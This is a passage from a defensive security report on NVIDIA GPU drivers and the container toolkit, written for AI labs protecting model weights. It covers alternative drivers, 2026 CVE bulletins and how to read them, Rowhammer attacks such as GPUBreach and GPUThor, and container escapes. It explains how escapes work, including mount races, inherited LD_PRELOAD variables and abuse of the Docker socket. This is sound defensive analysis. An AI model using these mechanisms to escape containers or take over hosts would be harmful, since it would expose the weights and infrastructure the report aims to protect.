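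A crash under fuzzing proves that a flaw exists, but a month without crashes is weaker evidence that there are none, because some flaws appear only after a particular sequence of requests or on a cluster with many GPUs. Testers can also send unusual commands to the GSP firmware, but without its source code they see little more than an error, a hang or a normal reply.

### Can an independent driver replace NVIDIA's?

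A lab would depend less on NVIDIA's kernel code if it could run CUDA on a driver that other people wrote. Linux has long included an alternative driver, Nouveau, much of which volunteers built by reverse engineering. It supports NVIDIA GPUs from the NV04 chips of the late 1990s onwards.

Nouveau has grown more dependent on NVIDIA's firmware. Since Linux 6.7, it can use the GSP, which is optional for the RTX 20 and 30 series and mandatory from the RTX 40 series on. Phoronix reported that the firmware files for these generations added 62 MB to Linux's firmware collection. AMD's whole folder, which covers more than a decade of GPUs, was 80 MB.

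NVIDIA's CUDA libraries do not run on Nouveau. They send requests in the format used by NVIDIA's own kernel driver, and NVIDIA doesn't promise to keep that format stable between releases. NVIDIA's open modules also can't be merged into the Linux kernel as they are. In 2022, NVIDIA said their code did not follow the kernel's design conventions.

A newer project, Nova, is meant to succeed Nouveau on GPUs that have a GSP. NVIDIA engineers and other Linux developers are writing it in Rust, a language that rules out many memory errors at compile time. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *nova NVIDIA GPU drivers*, it consists of nova-core, which handles the hardware and firmware, and nova-drm, which serves graphics and other programs. Rust for Linux's *Nova GPU Driver* explains that the design also limits how much software runs on the host when virtual machines share a GPU. Nova relies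 on the GSP to run the GPU and does not make the firmware open.

Nova was still under development in October 2026, according to *Nova*, a Linux Plumbers Conference talk by Krummrich and Hubbard (2026). In May 2026, patches from Courbot (2026), an NVIDIA engineer, addressed the driver's basic failure to stop the GSP when it detached from a GPU. Code for Hopper and Blackwell followed in August, according to 快科技's *开源GPU驱动再进一步！英伟达Nova大幅更新* (2026). CUDA was a topic for discussion at the Linux Plumbers Conference's *Nova GPU Workshop*, but Nova has no established way to run it.

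A third driver, nvdriver, already runs CUDA. Its first version, 0.1.0, appeared at the end of November 2026. OpenNET's *Первый выпуск nvdriver, написанного на Rust драйвера для GPU NVIDIA* (2026) reports that the driver works with unmodified CUDA and PyTorch and passed all 77 tests in a CUDA suite on a server with eight V100 GPUs. The developer wrote it in Rust and used Anthropic's Claude to help reverse-engineer calls to NVIDIA's driver, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Nvdriver* (2026).

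nvdriver replaces NVIDIA's main kernel module but still needs its closed user-space libraries. On current data center GPUs it cannot do away with the GSP firmware either, because the hardware starts only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. The V100 is a Volta GPU without a GSP, so the reported tests say little about how the driver performs on an H100 or GB200. It also raises the V100's memory clock above NVIDIA's limit, which may suit a hobbyist but is a questionable choice for a long training run. A frontier lab that adopted it today would exchange a widely used driver for one with almost no record.

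### Does publication help defenders or attackers more?

When NVIDIA released the source, it argued that outside review would improve the driver's security, and there is some evidence for this. Gu and colleagues and Yan and colleagues relied on the published code, and other researchers have found flaws by reading it. Defenders can also build monitoring into the driver, as Yan and colleagues did to capture GPU commands.

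It is harder to show that the open modules have fewer flaws than the proprietary ones. NVIDIA builds both from the same underlying source, so a flaw or a fix in one will often be in the other too. Counting reported flaws wouldn't show which has fewer, since publishing the source may lead people to find more flaws without changing how many exist.

Attackers can also read the code to look for unknown flaws, or compare two releases to find what NVIDIA has just fixed and then attack clusters that have not updated. Comparing releases also works on closed binaries, but it takes more skill and time. NVIDIA disguised the names in its proprietary module to make reverse engineering harder.

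That obstacle is getting weaker. NVIDIA's open modules do not support the V100, but nvdriver's developer produced a working driver for it with help from an AI model. NVIDIA's published header files may have made the job easier. Even so, the result suggests that an attacker with a large budget, such as the state in the SL5 threat model, could study a closed kernel module without much trouble. Publishing the source probably matters most to people who would never have paid for reverse engineering, including less wealthy attackers and most of the researchers who report flaws to NVIDIA.

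The stronger objection is that NVIDIA left the trusted core closed. Someone who wanted to hide malicious code in an NVIDIA release would do better to put it in the firmware or the CUDA libraries than in the published source. Whether or not the code is open, moving it to the GSP means that a flaw in it no longer gives an attacker immediate control of the host's kernel. But this benefit shrinks when the operator turns the IOMMU off, and it does little to protect the weights, which are already in the GPU's memory.

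## Reading the record of flaws in the driver and the CUDA libraries

NVIDIA announces flaws in its driver through security bulletins, which list each flaw's CVE number, severity score and the driver versions that fix it. For the closed firmware and libraries, a bulletin is often the only way an operator learns that a flaw existed. NVIDIA also files a record for each CVE number in the public CVE database, which scanning tools read. The bulletins and records are terse, and an operator who accepts them without further checking can misjudge which machines are safe.

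### CVE-2026-24187, field by field

The most severe flaw in the May 2026 bulletin, CVE-2026-24187, is a use-after-free in the Linux driver, meaning the driver frees a piece of memory but keeps using the old address. An attacker who gets their own data into that memory in the meantime can make the driver treat that data as trusted. In a kernel driver, this can be enough to take over the host.

The flaw's official record, MITRE's *CVE-2026-24187* (2026), lists the first fixed release in each of three driver branches: 595.71.05 for R595, 580.159.03 for R580 and 535.309.01 for R535. The affected products include "Tesla", NVIDIA's old name for its data center GPUs, so the record covers the A100 and H100 as well as gaming cards.

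In *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Security Bulletin (CVE-2026-24187)*, a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, a company with GPU servers on a financial customer's closed network asked which of them needed an update. The record settles the matter for four of the five driver versions in its inventory:

| Installed version | GPUs | First fixed release in the branch | Status for this flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
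| 580.173.02 | A100, L40S, H100 SXM | 580.159.03 | Fixed |
| 580.65.06 | L4 | 580.159.03 | Vulnerable |
| 535.261.03 | A100 | 535.309.01 | Vulnerable |
| 535.129.03 | L40S | 535.309.01 | Vulnerable |
| 575.57.08 | H100 NVL | None listed | Unclear |

A script has to compare these versions number by number, because sorting them as text puts 580.65.06 after 580.159.03, even though 580.65.06 is the older release.

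The record does not mention R575. Taken literally, "all driver versions prior to 595.71.05" would make 575.57.08 vulnerable, but it would also include 580.159.03, which has the fix. Scanners tend to treat 575.57.08 as unaffected, because that is the record's default status. For another May flaw with the same fixed releases, the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) uses Linux version ranges that start at 535, 580 and 595, according to CIRCL's *CVE-2026-24190 (GCVE-0-2026-24190)* (2026). A scanner that relies on those ranges does not flag 575.57.08.

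NVIDIA may have left R575 out because the flaw is absent there, or because it no longer issues fixes for that branch. Flaws do persist across branches. For example, the checks whose absence Lin and colleagues exploited were missing from releases before and after R575. It is safer to treat 575.57.08 as vulnerable and move to a branch with a listed fix.

The record lists the first fixed version for ordinary drivers, but the last vulnerable version for NVIDIA's virtual-GPU (vGPU) software. The entry "595.58.03" for a guest driver therefore means that 595.58.03 has the flaw. An operator who mistook it for the first fixed version would install a vulnerable release.

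Tenable's *NVIDIA Virtual GPU Manager Multiple Vulnerabilities (May 2026)* notes that the Nessus scanner does not test for the flaws and relies only on the version number the software reports. A lab that copied the fix into its own build of an older release would therefore still get a warning. A host can also have the new files on disk while the kernel still runs the old driver, since some updates take effect only after a reboot. On Linux, `/proc/driver/nvidia/version` shows which version is loaded.

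### What "local" means when every job can reach the driver

The company on the forum also asked whether it had to patch at all on a closed network, given that CVE-2026-24187 has a "local" attack vector. In CVSS, the scoring system for flaws, local means that an attacker has to run code on the machine or log in to it, rather than just send it network traffic. The attacker does not have to be in the building. This flaw requires only an ordinary account, without administrator rights, and no action by any other user.

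Every GPU job meets that condition, because a program must send requests to the driver to use the GPU. A closed network keeps outsiders from connecting, but malicious code can still arrive inside an approved container image or Python package, so the company still had a reason to patch. Its risk depended mainly on who wrote the code on those servers and how carefully anyone had checked it.

OSG's *HIGH NVIDIA GPU Display Drivers Multiple Vulnerabilities* (2026), an advisory for sites that share research computers, follows similar reasoning. It gives priority to shared and multi-user systems, worker nodes that offer GPU access, and machines that run code from outside.

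CVSS 3.1 gives less weight to local attacks. One of the factors multiplied in its formula is 0.55 for a local attack and 0.85 for a network attack. Changing the attack vector from local to network would raise the score of CVE-2026-24187 from 8.8 to 9.9. The flaw is technically local, but in a cluster where hundreds of people can submit jobs over the network, the higher score may better reflect the danger. CVSS lets operators adjust scores for their own environment, and Dell's *DSA-2026-015* (2026), an advisory on an earlier set of driver flaws, recommends considering such adjustments.

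Small differences between scores can also come from a single judgment. CVE-2026-24190, the flaw on CIRCL's page, scores 7.8. NVIDIA rated it the same as CVE-2026-24187 in every field except "scope", which records whether an attack can do damage beyond the vulnerable component. That distinction matters little in practice for a kernel driver, and the same Linux releases fix both flaws.

Other organizations may rate the flaws quite differently from NVIDIA. Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in NVIDIA GPU Display Drivers* (2026) rated every flaw in the May bulletin as low, including the one that NVIDIA scored at 8.8. An operator who sorts flaws by severity should know who assigned the ratings.

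### What the record leaves out

The two-sentence public description of CVE-2026-24187 gives the type of flaw and lists nearly every possible consequence, from a crash to code execution. It does not identify the function or even the kernel module that contains the flaw, so an operator cannot tell whether removing a module would help. The record also does not distinguish between the open and proprietary modules, describe a temporary workaround, or list signs of an attack that an operator could look for in logs.

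NVIDIA entered "UNKNOWN" for how the flaw was found, so its own staff, an outside researcher or an automated tool could have found it. NVIDIA reserved the flaw's CVE number on January 21, 2026, four months before it published the record, and reserved CVE-2026-24190 in the same millisecond. It evidently reserves numbers in batches, so the reservation date does not show when anyone discovered the flaw.

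A lab can fill some of these gaps by comparing the fixed release of the open kernel modules with the previous release. It would look for changes in when the driver frees an object or how it counts the object's remaining users.

### The bulletins of 2026

NVIDIA's driver bulletins from January, May and September 2026 differ greatly in size:

| Bulletin | Flaws | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| January 27 | At least 3 | Includes a use-after-free in the vGPU software and a crash in a Windows audio driver |
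| May 19 | 14 or 15 | The most severe is CVE-2026-24187, at 8.8 |
| September 30 | 114 | 98 in the driver and 16 in the vGPU software; the most severe is CVE-2026-47574, at 9.9 |

The number of flaws in the January bulletin is uncertain. BSI (2026), Germany's federal office for information security, gives the bulletin's date. *Security Bulletin* (2026), an unofficial copy, lists only two flaws, while Dell lists three driver flaws affecting its personal computers. Each list probably omits some flaws that the other includes.

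Cybersecurity Help counted 15 flaws for May, and TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack* counted 14. Neither explains its count, but the discrepancy doesn't matter to an operator in practice. NVIDIA had released the fixed Windows driver on April 28, three weeks before the bulletin, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA issues Security Bulletin for GeForce users*.

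The September bulletin is about eight times as large as May's. NVIDIA rated 63 of the driver flaws high and 35 medium, according to Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026). These flaws are in components such as the firmware and the kernel-mode parts of the Windows and Linux drivers. WinFuture's *Nvidia stellt wichtigen Sicherheits-Patch für ältere GeForce-GPUs bereit* (2026) lists 76 high-severity flaws, 37 medium and one critical for the whole bulletin. By subtraction, the vGPU software had 13 high-severity flaws, two medium and the critical one.

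WinFuture and Security NEXT both link to the same NVIDIA bulletin, whose title refers to the display driver in general. WinFuture, however, presented the update as a patch for gaming cards from the Maxwell, Pascal and Volta generations, which NVIDIA no longer fully supports, so an operator of H100 servers might reasonably have skipped the article. HardverFokusz.hu's *Kritikus Nvidia-frissítés érkezett régebbi GPU-khoz* (2026) lists 615.71.09 as one of the fixed Linux versions. The total of 98 includes both Windows and Linux flaws, so a Linux cluster has fewer to deal with.

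CVE-2026-47574, the critical flaw with the highest score in the bulletin, is in the Virtual GPU Manager for Linux. This program runs on a host and divides a physical GPU among several virtual machines, so a flaw in it can let one customer's virtual machine attack the host or other customers. A training cluster that runs jobs directly on the host and gives each job whole GPUs doesn't need this program, so this flaw would matter less to its operator than the lower-scoring ones in the kernel driver. A cloud provider that rents out fractions of GPUs would have to rank the Virtual GPU Manager flaw above the kernel driver flaws.

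### Why the number rose

The cause of the change is unknown. The longer interval between bulletins explains little of it, because 134 days passed between the May and September bulletins, compared with 112 between January and May.

AI-assisted bug finding could account for much of the rise, but the evidence is circumstantial. NVIDIA takes part in Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic has given selected organizations access to its Claude Mythos Preview model to secure their software. The project began in April 2026, early enough for its results to reach a September bulletin. Neither WinFuture nor Security NEXT attributes the flaws to AI or offers another explanation. If NVIDIA marks how it found the September flaws as it did in the May records, the records won't show whether AI helped find them.

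There are more ordinary explanations. NVIDIA may have audited a large body of old code, started giving separate numbers to flaws it once grouped, or received more reports from outside. Only some of the CVE records NVIDIA publishes are for the driver. A scorecard in the vulnerability database GCVE (2025) lists 326 NVIDIA records over 180 days and gives their quality a grade of C.

The rise does not show that the driver became less safe. The September release may have fixed years-old flaws that NVIDIA's engineers found with better tools. But an attacker with similar tools could have found some of those flaws too, and could find others that remain. Credits or discovery notes in the bulletin would help operators judge how many are left.

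### How the flaws arise

Security NEXT's summary of the September bulletin lists most of the familiar types of error in C code. A reviewer who knows a flaw's type can tell what a good fix should look like, even when NVIDIA publishes little else.

The best public explanation of a use-after-free in this driver comes from the French security company Quarkslab, which in October 2025 described two flaws in the open kernel modules. The first, CVE-2025-23300, was a null pointer dereference. When a program requested an unusual type of memory, the driver used a pointer that held no valid address. Linux normally responds to such an error by killing the thread responsible, and the rest of the machine keeps running.

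The driver also keeps a list of the threads currently executing its code. It stored each thread's entry on that thread's stack, the working memory the kernel reserves for it. If a thread died partway through a request, the kernel freed the stack, but the list still pointed to the entry. This was the use-after-free, CVE-2025-23280. Quarkslab showed that an unprivileged program could combine the two flaws to read and write kernel memory.

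NVIDIA fixed both flaws in its October 2025 updates. A patch for the null pointer alone would have blocked Quarkslab's route, but another crash could still have exposed the stale entry, so a reviewer should look for both changes. The case is also a reason not to dismiss flaws that seem to cause only a crash. For instance, the January bulletin lists denial of service as the worst effect of the audio-driver flaw, which was a null pointer dereference. That may be right, but the ratings cover each flaw by itself, not in combination with others.

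A buffer overflow happens when code copies more data into an area of memory than it can hold. In CVE-2025-23284, a malicious virtual machine could overflow a stack buffer in the Virtual GPU Manager and possibly execute code. The fix should check that the data fits in the buffer before copying it. If the driver calculates the data's length, it must also guard against integer overflow, in which a very large result wraps around to a small number and passes the check. An out-of-bounds read is a similar mistake in which code reads outside the intended area of memory, which can leak secrets stored nearby.

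According to NVD's *CVE-2026-24198 Detail* (2026), an "advanced attacker" could use a race condition in the Linux driver to leak sensitive memory. In a race condition, two operations access the same data at once, and the result depends on which gets there first. A typical fix adds a lock or makes one operation work from its own copy. Such a fix is hard to test because the faulty order may occur only once in millions of attempts. Cybersecurity Help assumes that an attacker exploiting this flaw already has high privileges, but the description on NVD's page doesn't include that condition.

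NVIDIA classifies CVE-2026-24190 as missing authorization rather than a memory error, meaning that the driver carries out a request without checking whether the caller has the right to make it. The flaw is in the kernel-mode layer on both Windows and Linux and can give a user improper access to GPU resources. Rewriting the driver in Rust would not remove this kind of flaw, because the compiler has no information about which users should have access to what. A reviewer should check that the fix covers every route to the protected operation, not just the one in the report.

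### Flaws in CUDA tools

NVIDIA's CUDA Toolkit, the package for writing GPU programs, also has flaws. Two of its tools, cuobjdump and nvdisasm, convert compiled GPU programs into a form people can read. In February 2025, Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported nine flaws in them. A malformed file could make the tools read outside their memory and crash or disclose a limited amount of information. Later that year, NVIDIA disclosed a more serious flaw in nvdisasm, CVE-2025-23308, which could let a malicious file run code with the permissions of the user who opened it.

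These flaws usually matter less than those in the kernel driver. A user has to run the tool on the attacker's file, and a successful attack gives the attacker access to that user's account, not the kernel. Production machines rarely need either tool, so operators can leave them out of container images for training and inference.

The ranking changes on machines that analyze files from outside. A security team might use nvdisasm to check a suspicious GPU program, and a build system might run cuobjdump automatically on everything it receives. If the account running these tools can sign releases or log in to the cluster, it could be more valuable to an attacker than root on a single worker node. This analysis should run in a disposable virtual machine with no credentials.

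A CUDA library runs with the job's privileges, so a flaw in it gives no new access to an attacker who already controls the job. The flaw matters when a legitimate job processes malicious input, because the attacker could then reach the weights the job has loaded.

### GPUBreach and error correction

GPUBreach, the attack by Lin and colleagues, started with a weakness in memory chips that no driver update can remove. Rowhammer could already change bits in GPU memory, but random changes had mostly damaged a victim's data, and the researchers wanted a change that would give them control.

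Lin and colleagues targeted the GPU's page tables. By adding code to the open kernel modules, they learned that the driver first places these tables far from users' data, where a program cannot disturb them. But when that region fills up, the driver puts new tables in the same pool as ordinary data. They found a way to steer a table into a spot with a weak memory cell. A flipped bit there redirected one of their program's entries to another page table, which let the program edit its own permissions.

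From then on it could read and write all of the GPU's memory. The researchers extracted cryptographic keys and a language model's weights, and altered cuBLAS. They then opened a root shell on the host, even with the IOMMU on, by exploiting the driver's missing checks on data that the GPU can write.

They demonstrated this on an RTX A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6 memory, with error-correcting code (ECC) turned off. They found two cloud providers that rented out such cards with ECC off by default. Turning it on can slow a card by up to 10 percent and take 6 percent of its memory. They did not show the attack on the HBM memory in data center GPUs such as the H100. NVIDIA's Rowhammer notice suggests that GPUs from Ampere through Blackwell may be affected, but that is much weaker evidence than a working attack.

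The condition about ECC is now out of date. In August 2026, University of Toronto researchers disclosed that they had gained root on an RTX A6000 with ECC enabled (*GPUThor*, 2026). NVIDIA had recommended ECC as the defense in July 2025 because it had stopped the bit changes in an earlier experiment.

The ECC on these cards corrects one wrong bit in a protected block and detects two, but when three bits are wrong, it can change the data to another wrong value without warning. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) reports that, with ECC off, the new method changed between 72,000 and 377,000 bits per gigabyte on four Ampere workstation cards, compared with 16 per gigabyte for an earlier attack. At the higher rate, several errors sometimes fell in the same block.

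ECC still makes the attack slower and easier to notice. During a day of attacks on one memory bank with ECC on, the card detected 11 errors it could not correct, and one undetected error corrupted data. Each of the 11 detected errors stopped every program on the GPU until someone reset it. Repeated uncorrectable errors on one card therefore deserve a security investigation as well as a hardware check. The researchers also recommend restricting untrusted GPU programs and not sharing a GPU between customers.

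All four cards use GDDR6, so GPUThor does not extend the result to HBM. The L4 and L40S servers in the forum company's inventory also use GDDR6, but neither GPUBreach nor GPUThor tested those models. A lab might use such cards for smaller inference jobs even if it trains only on GPUs with HBM.

The driver's missing checks are a separate problem from Rowhammer, and patches for known flaws did not add them. heise online's *Malicious code gaps in Nvidia GPU drivers closed* lists driver release 580.95.05 as fixing an earlier set of flaws, but Lin and colleagues found that it still lacked the checks. They reported their attack to NVIDIA in November 2025, and NVIDIA replied that it might update its Rowhammer notice. NVIDIA publishes that notice separately from its driver bulletins, so an operator who reads only the bulletins could miss an update.

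### Have attackers used these flaws?

No real-world attack through a flaw in NVIDIA's Linux driver is publicly known. For CVE-2026-24187, the US cybersecurity agency CISA entered "none" under exploitation on May 26, 2026, the day NVIDIA published the record. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-24187* (2026) shows that the flaw was not in CISA's catalog of known exploited flaws. Cybersecurity Help's *Use-after-free in NVIDIA Linux GPU Display Driver* listed no public exploit. heise online knew of no attacks on the flaws that driver version 580.95.05 fixed.

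CIRCL's page for CVE-2026-24190 includes a forecast from EPSS, a statistical model that estimates the chance that someone will exploit a flaw within 30 days. In June the estimate was 0.19 percent, lower than the estimates for about nine in ten known flaws. Such models are trained on attacks that defenders have observed, so they predict widespread attacks better than they predict a state's operation against one laboratory. An intruder who takes over the kernel can also erase evidence, and a developer that discovers the intrusion may not announce it.

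The lack of known attacks is therefore better evidence about ordinary criminals than about the attacker in the SL5 threat model. Criminals have easier ways into most companies, and a local flaw is useful to them only after they can run code on the machine. GPUBreach and Quarkslab's work show that skilled researchers can turn flaws in this driver into control of a host.

Working exploits have also begun to appear before fixes. Paganini (2026), in *Chaotic Eclipse Released A PoC For NVIDIA GreenSection Memory Corruption Zero-Day*, reported on September 7 that someone using the name Chaotic Eclipse had published exploit code for an NVIDIA memory-corruption zero-day, a flaw made public before a fix is available. NVIDIA published its bulletin of 114 flaws about three weeks later, but WinFuture's account of it does not mention GreenSection. The September update may therefore not fix the flaw, and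 operators should ask NVIDIA which release does and whether the flaw affects Linux.

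## How the container toolkit works and how its escapes happened

Flaws in NVIDIA's container toolkit take effect earlier than flaws in the GPU driver, while the host is preparing a container and before the program inside it starts. NVIDIA has published at least ten CVEs for the toolkit since September 2024. In most of them, a privileged program on the host handled files from a container image, and the image's author could arrange those files to make the program do something unintended.

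### How a GPU container starts

The steps below are for Docker with the toolkit in "legacy" mode, the default until October 2025. They follow the accounts of Wiz and kidbomb, in *NVIDIA Container Escape CVE 2025-23266 (aka NVIDIAEscape)*.

1. A user asks Docker, the container engine, to run an image. Docker writes a specification, which lists the program to start, its environment variables and the limits on the container. Some of those variables come from the image.
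2. Docker passes the specification to `nvidia-container-runtime`, which the toolkit has registered in Docker's settings. This program adds a hook to the specification and forwards it to runc, the standard low-level runtime.
3. runc creates the container's cgroups and its namespaces, which give it a separate view of files and processes. Then it calls the hook.
4. The hook runs on the host and uses a tool called `nvidia-container-cli`, part of the library libnvidia-container. The tool mounts the GPU's device files and the host's driver libraries in the container's directory tree. Mounting a file makes it appear in a second place without copying it.
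5. runc takes over again, applies the remaining security restrictions and starts the program.

The toolkit is most exposed at step 4, because the container's restrictions are not yet fully in force and the image's author chose nearly everything in the directory tree the hook works on.

Symbolic links, which are files that point to another path, are the main hazard. If a program in the finished container follows a link to `/etc`, it reaches the container's `/etc`. A program on the host that follows the same link reaches the host's `/etc`, unless it resolves the path from the container's root. The hook has to do this for every container path it uses.

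### CVE-2024-0132: checked once, used later

Most of the toolkit's mounts bring a file from the host into the container, so the image's author can't control the file's source. Wiz looked for exceptions and found one in CUDA forward compatibility, which lets a container built for a newer version of CUDA run on a host with an older driver by using compatibility libraries in the image. The toolkit looked for these libraries in one directory of the image and mounted them in another, so the image's author controlled both the source and the destination of the mount.

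Before mounting anything, the toolkit listed the libraries it had found and checked where each path led, treating the container's root as the top of the tree. It then mounted them one by one without checking again. This was a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) flaw, because a path could change between the check and the mount.

Each mount changed the directory tree, so an attacker could build an image in which one mount replaced the contents of the directory that the next mount would read from. A path that had led to an ordinary file during the check then led to a symbolic link out of the container. The kernel followed the link and mounted the host's entire root directory inside the container. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU's institutions, calls the flaw a type of race condition in its *Security Advisory 2024-104* (2024), but Wiz's attack did not depend on lucky timing, because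 the toolkit's own mounts changed where the path led.

Checking each path again just before mounting it would shorten the gap between the check and the mount but not eliminate it. A sound fix is to open the file once, confirm that it is inside the container, and mount that open file instead of looking up the path again. Another is to stop mounting files from the image.

The host's files appeared in the container as read-only, which would still let an attacker copy a lab's model weights or saved passwords. To take over the host as well, Wiz used Docker's control socket, a file through which local programs send Docker commands. A read-only mount prevents changes to files but does not block messages through a socket, so Wiz could start a new, privileged container with write access to the whole host. Docker's security team regards anyone with access to this socket as effectively root, according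 to Trend Micro's *Incomplete NVIDIA Patch to CVE-2024-0132 Exposes AI Infrastructure and Data*.

The flaw also affected gVisor, a Google sandbox that isolates containers more strongly, although Wiz's route through the Docker socket needed adjusting on some Linux distributions. Wiz found that the flaw was exploitable at several cloud providers. At some of them, it could have given an attacker control of a Kubernetes cluster shared by several customers.

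Operators who used CDI were not affected. A CDI file lists in advance the devices and files a container should receive, and the container runtime mounts them. The code in libnvidia-container that searched the image for compatibility libraries therefore never runs. Podman, an alternative to Docker, supports CDI directly.

### The first fix and its bypass

In September 2024, NVIDIA released a fix for CVE-2024-0132, which it scored 9.0 for severity, in version 1.16.2 of the toolkit, but the fix was incomplete. An operator who installed it promptly could have marked the flaw as closed while the hosts stayed vulnerable until February 2025.

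Several groups found that the patch was inadequate. Trend Micro studied it in October 2024 and disclosed the remaining TOCTOU flaw under its own number, ZDI-25-087. Wiz credits NVIDIA's security team with the same finding, and withheld the technical details of the original flaw until NVIDIA had dealt with the bypass. On February 14, Yupeng (2025) of Huawei also reported finding a bypass. The post to a public security mailing list, *CVE-2025-23359*, listed every version from 1.0.0 to 1.17.3 as affected.

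The bypass, CVE-2025-23359, has a severity score of 8.3 and affects the same step as the earlier flaw, when the toolkit mounts compatibility libraries from the image. Trend Micro outlined an attack that used two linked images instead of Wiz's one and also reached the container runtime's socket. A check that examines each image separately might miss such a pair.

In version 1.17.4, NVIDIA stopped mounting these libraries by default. This is more reliable than adding another check, because the dangerous operation no longer takes place. But NVIDIA kept a setting, `allow-cuda-compat-libs-from-container`, that restores the old behavior, and Trend Micro found that turning it on makes 1.17.4 exploitable again. Operators therefore need to check the configuration as well as the version number. MITRE's *CVE-2025-23359* describes a safer alternative for programs that need the libraries: adding the libraries'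 directory to the container's own search path. The program then finds them after the container has started, without relying on privileged code on the host, though some containers may become less portable between driver versions.

Public attack code for this flaw existed by April 2025, when CISA recorded a proof of concept. The Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium had no information about attackers using the flaw when it urged operators to update in *Warning high severity TOCTOU race condition vulnerability NVIDIA Container Toolkit*.

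Trend Micro's report also covers a separate problem that can make a host unusable. When Docker creates containers with several mounts that share changes with the host, it can leave entries in Linux's mount table after the containers stop. The table grows until Docker cannot create more containers and administrators cannot log in over the network. Docker's team had not established whether its runtime or the Linux kernel was responsible. Updating NVIDIA's toolkit does not fix this problem, so operators should watch the size of the mount table. Rapid growth can also be a sign of an attempted attack.

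### CVE-2025-23266: variables from the image

Some users still needed forward compatibility, so NVIDIA restored it in version 1.17.5, this time through a dedicated hook named `enable-cuda-compat`, according to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*. That hook was the main route for the next escape, which Wiz reported to NVIDIA on May 17, 2025, at the hacking contest Pwn2Own Berlin.

The flaw involved environment variables, not paths or timing. Every Linux program starts with a set of these variables, and some change how the program runs. One, `LD_PRELOAD`, makes Linux load an extra library into the program before any other. An image may set variables for the program it contains, which is normally harmless because that program is confined to the container.

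The toolkit's older hook ran at the "prestart" stage, where it got a clean set of environment variables. The new hook ran at the "createContainer" stage, where a hook inherits the container's variables unless its entry in the specification lists its own, and NVIDIA had not supplied a list. An image's author could therefore set a variable that made the hook, a privileged program on the host, load a library from the image and run the author's code as root. This took only three lines of build instructions and did not require a memory error.

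NVIDIA published its bulletin on July 15, 59 days after the report, and Wiz published its account two days later. The fixed version is 1.17.8. kidbomb compared the specifications before and after the fix and found that each hook now has its own list of variables, with one entry, `NVIDIA_CTK_DEBUG=false`. The value hardly matters for security, since having any list stops the hook from inheriting the image's variables.

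NVIDIA's notes for 1.17.8 don't explain this. They call it a bug-fix release and mention only that NVIDIA added a debugging variable to the hooks. A reviewer can confirm the fix by checking that every hook in the specification the toolkit generates has a list. A new hook without one could bring back the flaw.

The bulletin's version ranges need careful reading. CERT-Renater's *Note d'Information No. 2025/VULN454* (2025) reproduces them:

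| Product | Affected in CDI mode only | Affected in all modes | Fixed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container toolkit | Before 1.17.5 | 1.17.5 to 1.17.7 | 1.17.8 |
| GPU Operator | Before 25.3.0 | 25.3.0 | 25.3.1 |

NVIDIA's bulletin lists GPU Operator 25.3.1 as the version with the fix. Wiz's post lists that version as affected, but the bulletin is the better source for this.

CDI had protected users from the previous two escapes, but in this one the older versions were vulnerable only in CDI mode. Those versions did not have `enable-cuda-compat`, so other hooks must have inherited the variables, which fits the bulletin's reference to "some hooks" in the plural. Anyone using CDI with version 1.17.4 had to update, because NVIDIA's temporary remedy was to turn off `enable-cuda-compat`, which that version did not have.

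kidbomb found another condition. On version 1.17.7, the hook runs in legacy mode only if the operator has chosen it in a setting, because that version provides forward compatibility in another way by default. NVIDIA introduced the setting in 1.17.7, so it could not have protected 1.17.5 or 1.17.6. The bulletin makes no exception for it, and an operator should not treat a default 1.17.7 installation as safe.

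The security company Upwind argued that attackers were unlikely to exploit the flaw because they would have to run a container on a host with a GPU and the toolkit, only one optional hook was affected, and the boundaries between virtual machines would still hold. The point about virtual machines is sound. Having to run a container is a weaker obstacle in a frontier cluster, where ordinary users routinely start containers on GPU hosts, and the bulletin does not support the claim about a single hook. CISA's July 2025 assessment recorded no exploitation of the flaw but rated the technical impact of a successful attack as "total".

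### Other flaws of the same kind

The July 2025 bulletin also fixed CVE-2025-23267, a flaw in `update-ldcache`, the hook that rebuilds the index programs in a container use to find their libraries. A crafted image could make the hook follow a link to the wrong place. NVIDIA scored the flaw at 8.5 and listed data tampering and denial of service as consequences, but no loss of confidentiality. In *CVE-2025-23267*, a post to the same mailing list that Yupeng used, liyajie (2025) warned that the flaw might lead to a container escape. SUSE's *Security update for nvidia-container-toolkit* describes it that way too. A lab concerned about its weights should plan for an escape, even though NVIDIA's rating implies that the weights were not at risk.

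NVIDIA had already tried to harden this hook by moving it into isolated namespaces in version 1.17.7, but that version is still listed as affected. Isolation can reduce what a misdirected program can reach, but it does not guarantee that the program handles links correctly.

SUSE lists five more flaws from 2024. CVE-2024-0133 let a crafted image tamper with data in the host's file system. CVE-2024-0134 let a crafted image create files on the host, because symbolic links the toolkit made as a container started could point outside the container's root. NVIDIA fixed this flaw in version 1.17.0. CVE-2024-0135, CVE-2024-0136 and CVE-2024-0137 are all cases of "improper isolation". According to its CVE record, CVE-2024-0135 let an image alter a program on the host.

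Altering a host program is serious because the change remains after the container stops. In version 1.17.3, the toolkit began running a temporary copy of `ldconfig`, the host program that builds the library index, and stopped using a copy chosen by the container unless the operator allows it. NVIDIA does not link these changes to particular CVEs in its notes, but they are the kind of change that would help protect against such an attack.

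### CVE-2026-24260: a race with few details

On July 1, 2026, NVIDIA disclosed another TOCTOU flaw, CVE-2026-24260, with a score of 8.5. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) shows that the flaw affects every toolkit version up to 1.19.0 and every GPU Operator version up to 26.3.1. An attacker might use it to run code, gain privileges and tamper with data. As of early December 2026, it appears to be the toolkit's latest CVE.

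The record doesn't specify which hook or mode has the flaw, or whether an attacker needs a crafted image. Versions 1.18 and 1.19 use CDI by default, so it is safest to assume that CDI users are affected until NVIDIA states otherwise. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* reports that no available temporary remedy meets the company's standards, and that version 1.19.1 contains the fix.

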